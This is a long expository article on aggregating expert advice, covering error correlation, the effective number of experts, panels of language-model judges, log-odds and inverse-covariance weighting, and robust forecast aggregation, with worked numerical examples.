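For two experts whose errors are unrelated, the correlation measured after T rounds has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.07 after 200 rounds. That is precise enough for an average over many pairs. But a panel of nine has 36 correlations and a panel of 21 has 210, and some will look high or low by chance. These chance errors most affect methods that compute weights from the whole correlation matrix, which the next section covers.

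### Why agreement is not error correlation

Agreement rates, which people often use to judge how similar two experts are, count both being right together and being wrong together, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Two independent doctors who are each right on 90 percent of two-option cases agree on 82 percent of them because both are usually right, even though their errors are uncorrelated. Two doctors who are each right 60 percent of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 agree on only 76 percent. A coordinator who looked for diversity by choosing the pair that agreed less would get the doctors who are both less accurate and more redundant.

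Gorbett and colleagues use an identity that separates the two influences on joint error:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the experts' error rates and r is their error correlation. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent experts are both wrong in 0.5 percent of rounds, while experts whose errors overlap as much as possible are both wrong in 5 percent. In the second case r is still only 0.69, because the less accurate expert makes some mistakes alone. When experts differ greatly in accuracy, r can therefore be low even though their errors overlap heavily.

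The identity also shows why a lower correlation may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge factual claims and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent against 9.8 percent, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. Differences in accuracy between pairs affected this rate more than differences in correlation did.

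When a question has three or more options, experts who are all wrong can still give different answers, which harms a vote less than if they all gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent by chance. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture.

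### The effective number of experts

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three language models, each about 82 percent accurate, on judging how prediction-market questions had turned out. A majority vote of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 91 percent of the time, but the models' majority vote was right 82.93 percent of the time. The *effective number of experts* measures how much this kind of overlap in errors reduces the useful size of a panel.

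Suppose n experts each err with probability e, and every pair of them has an error correlation of r. Their covariance matrix has n diagonal entries of e(1 − e) and n(n − 1) other entries of r × e(1 − e). Adding them all up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of the panel that is wrong in a round:

Variance = (e(1 − e) / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, uses this formula to explain why its best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points. A panel of m independent experts would have a variance of e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

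Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Dividing the top and bottom of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) by n gives 1 / (1/n + (1 − 1/n)r). As n grows, 1/n approaches zero, so the effective number of independent experts approaches 1/r. At a correlation r of 0.1, nine experts are worth five independent ones, and no panel is worth more than ten. At 0.4, nine are worth about 2.1, and no panel is worth more than 2.5.

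In real panels, the correlation varies from pair to pair, so researchers usually put the mean correlation into the formula. Another method is to divide n by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how strongly the experts' errors follow their main shared pattern. This eigenvalue is 1 if all errors are independent and n if all errors are perfectly correlated. If every pair has the same correlation r, it equals 1 + (n − 1)r, so the two methods agree. They can differ when the panel is split into camps. For the earlier panel of seven doctors from one school and three from another, with independent errors between the schools, the mean correlation gives 1.7 effective experts and the eigenvalue gives 1.4.

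The ceiling of 1/r limits how steady the panel's vote share can become, but it doesn't directly limit how often the majority is right. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with each doctor right 95 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each doctor right 55 percent of the time. The doctors err independently within each half, but their errors have an overall correlation of 0.21 because they all struggle with the same hard cases. The ceiling is then 4.7 effective experts, yet a large enough panel would get nearly every case right, since most of its members are right even on the hard ones. If each doctor were right on only 45 percent of the hard cases, the same panel would get nearly all of those cases wrong and be right about 50 percent of the time overall.

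*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model to the votes of 28 language models. In this model, a shared factor sometimes makes most of a committee wrong. When errors are positively correlated in this way, some error remains however large the committee grows.

Pairwise correlations also miss patterns that involve three or more experts. Suppose three experts are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, so the effective number of experts is three. The majority is right 75 percent of the time if the number of wrong experts in each round is always odd, but only 25 percent of the time if it is always even. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

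Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that this gap matters in practice. A method that always picks one of the experts' answers, as a vote or a router does, must fail whenever all of them are wrong. Among 67 language models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, but a coordinator can count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from r.

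### Nine judges, two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement of this kind for language models. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. On MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each of these three data sets supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. On another 1,000 items, from RewardBench, the models judged which of two answers was better.

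| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

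On MNLI, the main data set, the eigenvalue version gave 2.16 effective judges, almost the same as the 2.18 from the mean correlation. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would have only 2.6 effective judges. The first five judges accounted for 1.96 of the 2.18, and the other four added 0.22.

Kohli predicted what independent judges would have achieved by first measuring how often each judge confused each pair of labels at three levels of difficulty (low, medium and high human disagreement). Kohli then simulated each item 10,000 times, drawing each judge's vote independently from those rates. Because the rates depend on difficulty, the simulation accounts for all judges doing worse on hard items. This shared difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the 22-point shortfall, or 13.5 percent with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

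The judges often erred on the same items. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51, though fewer than one such failure would be expected if they voted independently. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, so a coordinator who treated nine matching votes as nearly certain would be mistaken about one time in eleven.

Wrong labels may explain part of this result. Where people disagree, the most common label may be wrong, and then the judges who gave the better answer are all marked wrong on the same item. Of the 51 items that all judges failed, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement. But on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. RewardBench, which does not rely on a vote of 100 annotators, gave an even lower figure, so doubtful labels probably account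 for a minor part of the result.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours the humans, since their own majority defines the correct answer. The estimate also uses labels drawn at random from the pooled human answers, not the records of ten particular people.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the instructions made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Removing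 any one of six judges would have improved the panel's vote on MNLI.

### Beating the average judge and beating the best one

The influential paper *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) had recommended panels. Its panel of three smaller models cost seven to eight times less to run than a single GPT-4 Turbo judge, and it did consistently well across settings in which no single judge was always best. Kohli sees no contradiction between that paper and the newer study, because the paper compared panels with the average judge and the newer study compared them with the best one.

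In Kohli's data, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI. The panel beat that average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. Voting removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but when the panel shares the remaining mistakes, the weaker judges mostly outvote the best judge rather than correct it.

A coordinator needs labelled cases to find the best judge, so one with no record of outcomes is safer with the panel. A coordinator with a few hundred outcomes may do better with a single judge. The top score among nine judges is partly luck, which can explain a gap of 0.2 points on 1,000 items but not the 6.5 points by which the best judge beat the panel on SNLI.

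*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel that beat its best member. The panel had 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different prompts, and they assessed whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same model and 0.34 between judges built on different models. Among panels of three judges, those with three models and one prompt each scored 91.8 percent on average, and those with one model and three prompts scored 89.9 percent.

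The full panel scored about 95 percent and its best single judge 92.1 percent, but the scoring favours the panel. For 88.9 percent of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label as correct because the panel's vote agreed with it, so the panel could not be marked wrong on them. From an audit of 400 such cases, they estimate that about 2.4 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. Correcting for this would lower the panel's score to about 93 percent. The best judge would score between 90 and 94 percent, depending on how many of those errors it shared with the panel. The panel may still be better, but its three-point lead is uncertain.

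### Whether experts who err differently help

When experts share errors, choosing members who err differently should help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups of models chosen for diversity with groups of similar ability. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. Most gains were small, such as 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The largest reduction in wrong answers was 4.3 per 100, on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there because they more often failed to settle on an answer.

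Mixing people with models changes the panel more. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping demographic groups, for example "men" for "women". People had judged the same headlines in an earlier experiment. The average person was right 55 percent of the time and the average model 61 percent, but the models' errors overlapped far more. Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap with Yule's Q-statistic, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when at least one of the two experts never errs alone. Q averaged 0.855 between models, 0.387 between people and 0.548 in mixed groups.

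These Q values shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number, because Q is usually higher than the correlation. For two judges who are each wrong 32 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a Q of 0.71.

The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight. "Top models" are those that scored best on a general knowledge test. The weights come from headlines not used for testing. In the last column, the weights can differ for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender.

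| Group of eight | Plain average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.611 | 0.671 | 0.749 |
| Random models | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| Random models and people | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.777 |
| Top models | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.752 |
| Top models and people | 0.678 | 0.772 | 0.813 |

Replacing some of the top models with people raised the plain average from 0.654 to 0.678, although individually the people did little better than chance. Replacing random models with people lowered it slightly. The best single model, GPT-4o, scored 0.721, higher than any plain average in the table. In this experiment, diversity helped mainly when the group also had outcomes to learn weights from. The plain average of random models stopped improving at about four members, while groups of people kept improving up to 16, the largest size tested. These results come from one set of headlines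 and from models that newer ones have overtaken.

Whether experts hear each other's advice also affects how much they add. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then decides, with a *hybrid confirmation tree*. In the tree, a person and the AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. If all three err independently, the tree is right with probability

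p(H)p(AI) + p(H)²(1 − p(AI)) + (1 − p(H))p(AI)p(H)

where p(H) is a person's accuracy and p(AI) the system's. The terms cover the case where the first person and the AI are both right, the case where only the people are right, and the case where the tiebreaker sides with a correct AI against the first person. With people at 0.7 and the AI at 0.8, the sum is 0.826, the same as the majority vote of A, B and C. The tree is in fact that vote, except that it calls the third voter only when the others disagree, which here is in 38 percent of cases.

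Berger and colleagues applied both arrangements to ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopy findings and deepfake videos. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. When a correct AI recommendation contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas the tiebreaker reached the same correct answer 71 percent of the time.

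When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker was right only 47 percent of the time. This suggests that cases which mislead the AI also tend to mislead people, even when neither has seen the other's answer. People who saw the AI's wrong advice did better, keeping their correct judgement 80 percent of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

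The tree also uses more labour than the arrangement it beat, because it needed another person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the data set, and some of its advantage may come from that extra opinion. It did badly where people had little to contribute. When judging fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. In three of seven comparisons on those reviews, people who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed the tree, and following the AI alone would have been better still.

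### Hearing one expert at a time

All these measurements require several experts to answer the same case, which can be too expensive, for instance when each specialist charges a fee. A coordinator who consults one doctor per patient can still estimate every doctor's accuracy, but cannot observe whether their errors are correlated. If B and C are each right on 70 percent of the patients they see, the coordinator cannot tell whether C copies B or judges independently, however many patients there are.

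Saad and Blanchard study how this affects a learner that observes experts for T rounds and then forecasts new cases. The learner's excess loss is how much worse its forecasts are than the best expert's, under losses such as squared error. If it sees one expert per round, there are problems on which its excess loss is of the order of 1/√T with a probability of at least 10 percent, however it chooses whom to ask. If it sees two experts in each round and may combine two in its forecast, it can reduce this to the order of 1/T. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the excess loss is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

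Their method drops any expert that another has clearly outperformed. With enough shared rounds, it then takes one of the remaining experts, finds the other remaining expert who disagrees with it most, and forecasts the average of the two. Averaging helps because of a simple identity for squared error. If the forecasts are a and b and the outcome is y, then

((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)²

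The loss of the averaged forecast is never more than the mean of the two experts' losses, and the gain grows with the square of their disagreement. For forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 and an outcome of 0.5, the experts' losses are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05, while the averaged forecast loses only 0.01. If the remaining experts barely disagree, they are all close to the best one, and the learner can use any of them. The learner must see the forecasts side by side to know which situation it is in.

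The result covers numerical forecasts, which the learner can average. It doesn't cover choices between treatments, where giving half of drug X and half of drug Y may not be an option. Both kinds of problem need shared rounds, in which the experts judge the same case. Nine doctors form 36 pairs, so a coordinator who consults two doctors per patient needs 7,200 patients, and 14,400 opinions, to see every pair 200 times. Asking all nine about the same 200 patients gives the same coverage with 1,800 opinions. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 shared cases.

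## Setting weights from the track record, or without one

The weight each doctor should get depends on what the coordinator knows about them. At first the coordinator may have only the recommendations themselves. After some months there may be a record of who was right, and eventually enough shared cases to estimate which doctors tend to be wrong on the same cases. Better information allows better rules, but a rule that relies on poor estimates can do worse than an unweighted vote.

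### The equal vote

If the coordinator cannot tell the doctors apart, equal weights are the natural choice. For numerical forecasts judged by squared error, no other fixed weighting has a lower expected error. Suppose three doctors are given unequal weights, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign these weights, and all have the same expected error because the coordinator has no information that distinguishes the doctors. Averaging the six weightings gives each doctor one third, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors.

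This argument holds even if some doctors are better than others, as long as the coordinator has no idea which. When the coordinator does know how good each one is, the simple average is the best linear combination only if the experts have similar expertise and are all equally correlated with one another, as Abels and colleagues note.

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites evidence that a combined forecast is usually more accurate than a randomly chosen member's. It also warns that equal weights leave the combined forecast vulnerable to malicious or uninformed forecasters. D's vote harms the small panel's result in this way.

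### Guarding against the worst case

The probabilities experts give contain some information about who knows more. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 99 percent has probably seen stronger evidence than one who says 50 percent. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) studied how well a coordinator can use these probabilities without any record of the experts' past performance.

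In their model, two doctors know how common the disease is. Each sees some private evidence and reports the correct probability of disease given that evidence. The benchmark is an omniscient aggregator who knows the base rate, sees both doctors' evidence and knows how that evidence is generated. A rule's loss is the average squared difference between its forecast and the omniscient aggregator's, and its regret is its largest loss across all possible ways of generating the evidence. Regret here is therefore defined for a single round and measured against a much stronger benchmark than the best expert.

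Without further assumptions, the coordinator can guarantee nothing better than always forecasting 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25. Suppose each doctor runs one test, and the disease is present exactly when the two results differ. If each test is equally likely to come out either way, neither result alone indicates whether the disease is present, so both doctors report 0.5. The coordinator learns nothing from these reports, although the omniscient aggregator can tell from the two results whether the disease is present.

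The guarantees improve if one doctor sees everything the other sees and more, even if the coordinator doesn't know which doctor that is. The simple average then has a regret of 0.0625. In its worst case, one doctor knows only a base rate of 50 percent and the other knows the truth, so the average is always 0.25 away from the right answer. Following the more extreme forecast has a regret of at least 0.0714, because the less informed doctor sometimes gives the more extreme forecast. The best possible rule is a compromise between these two. It weights each forecast x in proportion to its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), or to the square root of the precision if the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. Its regret is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.15 from the omniscient forecast.

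Arieli and colleagues also considered doctors whose evidence is independent once the patient's true condition is fixed. The omniscient forecast then depends only on the two reports, x₁ and x₂, and the base rate μ:

Odds of disease = [x₁/(1 − x₁)] × [x₂/(1 − x₂)] × [(1 − μ)/μ]

The correct combined forecast depends heavily on the base rate. If the doctors say 60 and 90 percent, it is 93 percent when the base rate is 50 percent, 82 percent when the base rate is 75 percent, and 70 percent when the base rate is 85 percent. A coordinator who doesn't know the base rate can guess that it equals the average of the two forecasts, here 75 percent. This rule has a regret of 0.0260. Some algebra shows that when the forecasts are no more than 0.4 apart, the rule gives exactly the same combined forecast as the precision weights, so in those cases the coordinator doesn't need to know whether the doctors'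 evidence is nested or independent.

Later work has nearly closed the gap between this rule and the theoretical limit of 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) showed how to compute near-optimal rules. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) found an explicit formula, based on adding log-odds, with a regret just below 0.0226. For outcomes that stay uncertain however much evidence the experts have, such as tomorrow's rain, their formula has a regret of 0.0255. No rule can get below 0.0234 in that setting, and the older rules they tested all exceeded 0.03.

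In a long series of decisions, the coordinator does not have to guess the base rate. Chen and colleagues point out that an expert's correct probabilities must average out to the base rate. In the model with independent evidence, a coordinator who knows how often one expert gives each forecast can therefore calculate it without seeing any outcomes, and the regret falls to zero.

Adding experts may not help a coordinator who doesn't know the base rate. Suppose three quarters of a large group of doctors put the chance of disease at 75 percent and the rest put it at 25 percent. If the base rate is 50 percent and each doctor ran a test that is right three times out of four, the disease is present. If instead the base rate is 70 percent and the test reads high for 96 percent of sick patients and 75 percent of healthy ones, the doctors would give the same forecasts, but the disease is absent because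 only three quarters of the tests read high. Arieli and colleagues linked many such pairs of situations to prove that every rule's worst-case regret approaches 0.25 as the number of experts grows. The omniscient aggregator keeps improving with more experts, while the coordinator may still be unable to tell the two situations apart.

These results describe the least favourable case, and most panels will be kinder. They do show which missing facts cause the trouble.

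### Asking the experts about each other

In the example of the large group, the coordinator could settle the question by also asking each doctor what share of colleagues will put the chance of disease at 75 percent. Depending on their own test result, the doctors would predict between 37.5 and 62.5 percent with the 50 percent base rate, and between 80 and 91 percent with the 70 percent base rate. The actual share is 75 percent in both situations, so the opinion that disease is present is more popular than predicted only when it is right. Prelec and colleagues developed this idea into the "surprisingly popular" method, which finds the truth in very large groups of similar experts.

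*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) examines whether the idea still works with two experts. In its example, two marketing experts advise a company on whether to launch a product now or wait, and each estimates the chance that the other will recommend launching. One recommends launching and estimates 40 percent, while the other recommends waiting and estimates 20 percent. When the experts disagree, the rule is to launch if the two estimates add up to no more than 100 percent. Here they add up to 60, so the company launches. This amounts to following the expert who predicted the other's answer more accurately.

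The table gives the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee. Regret is an omniscient adviser's probability of choosing correctly minus the rule's.

| Assumption about the two experts | May the rule toss a coin? | Recommendations only | With predictions of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent evidence | No | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Independent evidence | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
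| Independent evidence, equal quality | Yes | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Same, and each expert's advice always varies with the evidence | Yes | 0.172 | about 0.167 |

The large gain from the predictions disappears if the coordinator may toss a coin to settle disagreements. With equally good experts, the launch rule does worse than following the same expert every time, with a regret of 0.333 compared with 0.172. The theory therefore gives little reason to collect such predictions from two experts, although larger groups may benefit. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* derives each forecaster's weight from predictions of what the others will say, and reports that this produced better probability forecasts than existing methods when past performance was unavailable.

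### Advice with some randomness in it

A bare recommendation also doesn't show how close the decision was. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) found in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* that a group can recover some of this information if its members don't always choose the option they think best.

In their example, advisers recommend buying or selling a share that rises in 25 percent of cases. Each adviser privately sees one of two signals. After the bad signal the share never rises, and after the better one it rises 40 percent of the time. A perfectly rational adviser recommends selling in both cases and is right 75 percent of the time, but consulting more such advisers adds nothing because they all say "sell". A less consistent adviser recommends buying in 27 percent of cases after the better signal and in less than 1 percent after the bad one, and is right only 71 percent of the time.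 But if two such advisers both say "buy", both have almost certainly seen the better signal, and the share has a 56 percent chance of rising. A coordinator who buys only when both say so is right 75.4 percent of the time.

The gain in this example is tiny. The main theorem covers experts who have independent evidence of the same kind and all err at random to the same degree. If their choices are random enough, majority vote has the lowest worst-case regret of any rule. How random they must be depends on the size of the group. With larger groups of highly rational experts, a more complicated rule can do better.

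Huang and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, by changing its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. They drew 20 answers to each of 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Single answers were best at 0, but votes among three or five answers were better at 0.5 and 1 than at 0. This is partly because the model gives nearly the same answer every time at temperature 0, so a vote has almost nothing to combine. The result supports varying a single model's answers before taking a vote, but not replacing good doctors with erratic ones. Huang and colleagues leave correlated evidence and mixed levels of rationality to future work.

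### Inferring reliability from agreement

A coordinator with many past cases but no outcomes can compare the doctors' answers with one another. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It treats the majority answer in each case as correct at first and estimates each doctor's error rates against those answers. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

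The method works because independent experts can agree more often than chance only by tracking the same truth. With two equally likely options, and experts who are equally accurate whichever option is right, the agreement rate of experts i and j satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

where p is an expert's accuracy. On the small panel, A agrees with B and with C in 62 percent of rounds, and B and C agree with each other in 58 percent. The left-hand side is therefore 0.24 for each pair that includes A and 0.16 for B and C. Multiplying the two values of 0.24 and dividing by 0.16 gives 0.36, which is (2p − 1)² for A. A's accuracy must then be 0.8, or else 0.2. Agreement alone cannot distinguish a panel with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 from one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the coordinator has to assume that most experts are better than chance.

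Correlated errors badly distort the method's estimates. If C copies B, those two agree in every round, while each still agrees with A in 62 percent. The same calculation then gives B and C an accuracy of 100 percent and A an accuracy of 62 percent. The coordinator would ignore the best expert and trust a pair who are right 70 percent of the time. The same can happen with real panels. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on some items, and a method based on agreement would count those items in their favour. Even a modest sample of cases with known outcomes helps to expose such mistakes.

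### Log-odds weights for known accuracies

Suppose the coordinator knows every expert's accuracy, the experts err independently, and the two options X and Y are equally likely to be right. Nitzan and Paroush found the best possible voting rule for this case in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof.

If X is right, everyone who recommended X is right and everyone who recommended Y is wrong. The probability of seeing these votes is therefore the product of p for the supporters of X and 1 − p for the supporters of Y. If Y is right, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each supporter of X and the inverse factor for each supporter of Y. Taking the natural logarithm, ln, turns the product into a sum, in which each expert has the weight

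w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The coordinator picks the side with the larger total weight. This is always the more probable option, so no other rule can be right more often.

| Expert | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.386 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.847 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.847 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.386 |

Without D, the weighted vote always gives the same decision as a plain majority. B and C have a combined weight of 1.694, which exceeds A's 1.386, so any two of the three outvote the third, and the accuracy is 0.826. A would need an accuracy above 0.845 to overrule B and C. Many different weightings therefore lead to the same decisions, and small errors in the weights often have no effect.

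D's negative weight turns a recommendation of X into support for Y, so D counts as a second expert with an accuracy of 0.8. A and the reversed D are both right in 64 percent of rounds, and together they outweigh B and C. In another 32 percent, exactly one of them is right and their weights cancel. B and C then decide, with a coin toss if they disagree, and are right 70 percent of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.864. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that such reversals, although mathematically optimal, can be problematic in real life, for instance if the coordinator has misjudged D.

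Berend and Kontorovich also define the committee potential Φ as the sum of (p − ½)w over all experts, and prove that the probability of a wrong decision is at most e^(−Φ/2). This bound is loose for a small panel. Here Φ is 1.17, so the bound is 0.56, while the actual error is 0.136. The formula for Φ is more useful for comparing experts, since one expert with an accuracy of 0.8 adds as much to Φ as 41 experts with an accuracy of 0.55.

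The rule needs adjusting when its assumptions fail. If X is right in 90 percent of cases before anyone gives advice, the coordinator should add ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197, to X's side, which is more than A's weight. With K options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other K − 1, the same derivation gives a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 40 percent of the time then gets a negative weight with two options but a positive one, 0.69, with four. Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. Liu and Etesami note that the known guarantees generally require two options or a large number of experts.

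Copying does more damage, because the rule counts copied evidence twice. If C copies B, the two together still outweigh A, as they would in a plain majority vote.

### Log-odds weights from a short record

In practice the coordinator has only estimates of the experts' accuracies. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a case in which judges who know the experts estimate their competence and convert the estimates into log-odds. More often the estimate is the share of an expert's past answers that were right. A doctor who has been right five times out of five then has an estimated accuracy of 1, so the log-odds weight is infinite and the doctor would overrule everyone else.

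For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight p − ½, where p is the expert's estimated accuracy. This weight is roughly proportional to the log-odds when p is close to one half, and it can never exceed 0.5. However, it gives an outstanding expert too little weight. With true accuracies of 0.99 and 0.6, the log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41, a ratio of 11 to 1, while the simpler weights have a ratio of about 5 to 1. For long records, they recommend putting the estimated accuracies into the log-odds formula. A record is long in this sense when each expert has had many right answers and many wrong ones, so a very good expert needs a longer record than a mediocre one.

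A Bayesian approach, which Berend and Kontorovich also discuss, avoids the choice between the two. In its simplest form, the coordinator adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. Five out of five then counts as six out of seven, with a weight of ln 6, or 1.79. The weight for 80 out of 100 barely changes, from 1.386 to 1.35. The doctor with five cases still gets more weight, which may seem too generous. A coordinator who doubts that many doctors are right more than 80 percent of the time can add more imaginary answers, with right and wrong in the ratio typical of the profession.

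### Inverse-covariance weights for numerical advice

When the advice is numerical, the coordinator can take the overlap between experts' errors into account directly. Let C be the error covariance matrix and let the weights θ add up to 1. The error of the weighted forecast is then the weighted average of the experts' errors, and its mean square is

Error = sum over all pairs n, m of θₙθₘCₙₘ

(The sum includes each expert paired with itself.) At the minimum, every expert's error must have the same covariance with the error of the combined forecast. Otherwise the coordinator could improve the forecast by moving a little weight from an expert with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance. Solving that condition gives the best weights:

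θₙ = (sum of row n of C⁻¹) / (sum of all entries of C⁻¹)

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The resulting error is 1 divided by the sum of all entries of C⁻¹. If some experts always guess too high or too low, the coordinator should first subtract each expert's average error, since a constant bias is easy to remove.

Abels and colleagues work out several special cases. If all N experts have the same error a and every pair has the same covariance c, equal weights are best and the error is

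(a − c)/N + c

With a = 0.2 and c = 0.08, the error is 0.2 with one expert, 0.093 with nine and just over 0.08 with a thousand. Adding experts reduces only the part of the error that they do not share. The effective number of experts describes the same limit.

If the experts are independent but unequal, each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that expert's error, and the combined error is 1 divided by the sum of those inverses. Take five experts with errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The inverses are 5, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1, which add up to 11.42, so the combined error is 0.088. The best expert gets 44 percent of the weight and the worst 9 percent. Following the best expert alone leaves an error of 0.2, and a plain average leaves 0.12, so most of the gain over the best expert comes from averaging at all. (The preprint by Abels and colleagues prints a shortcut for evenly spaced errors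 that would make the improvement over the best expert 0.27 in this example. That cannot be right, because the best expert's whole error is only 0.2. The general formula gives an improvement of 0.112.)

When experts are unequal and correlated, one can receive a negative weight even if their advice is useful. Suppose two experts have error variances of 0.2 and 0.6, with a covariance of 0.3. The best weights are 1.5 for the better expert and −0.5 for the other, which give a combined error variance of 0.15. The weaker expert exaggerates the better expert's mistakes, so subtracting some of the weaker expert's advice cancels part of the shared mistake. But if the true covariance is 0.2, the same weights give an error variance of 0.30. If negative weights are forbidden, the better expert gets all the weight, and the error variance is 0.2 whatever the true covariance.

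A low squared error doesn't guarantee that the combined forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that events it puts at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how to combine calibrated experts into a better forecaster that is also calibrated. They find this computationally tractable only if the combined forecast may include some randomness.

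### The forecast combination puzzle

When economists combine real forecasts, equal weights often do better than estimated ones. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, though similar findings go back to the 1980s. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, also finds that the simple average often beats more sophisticated schemes.

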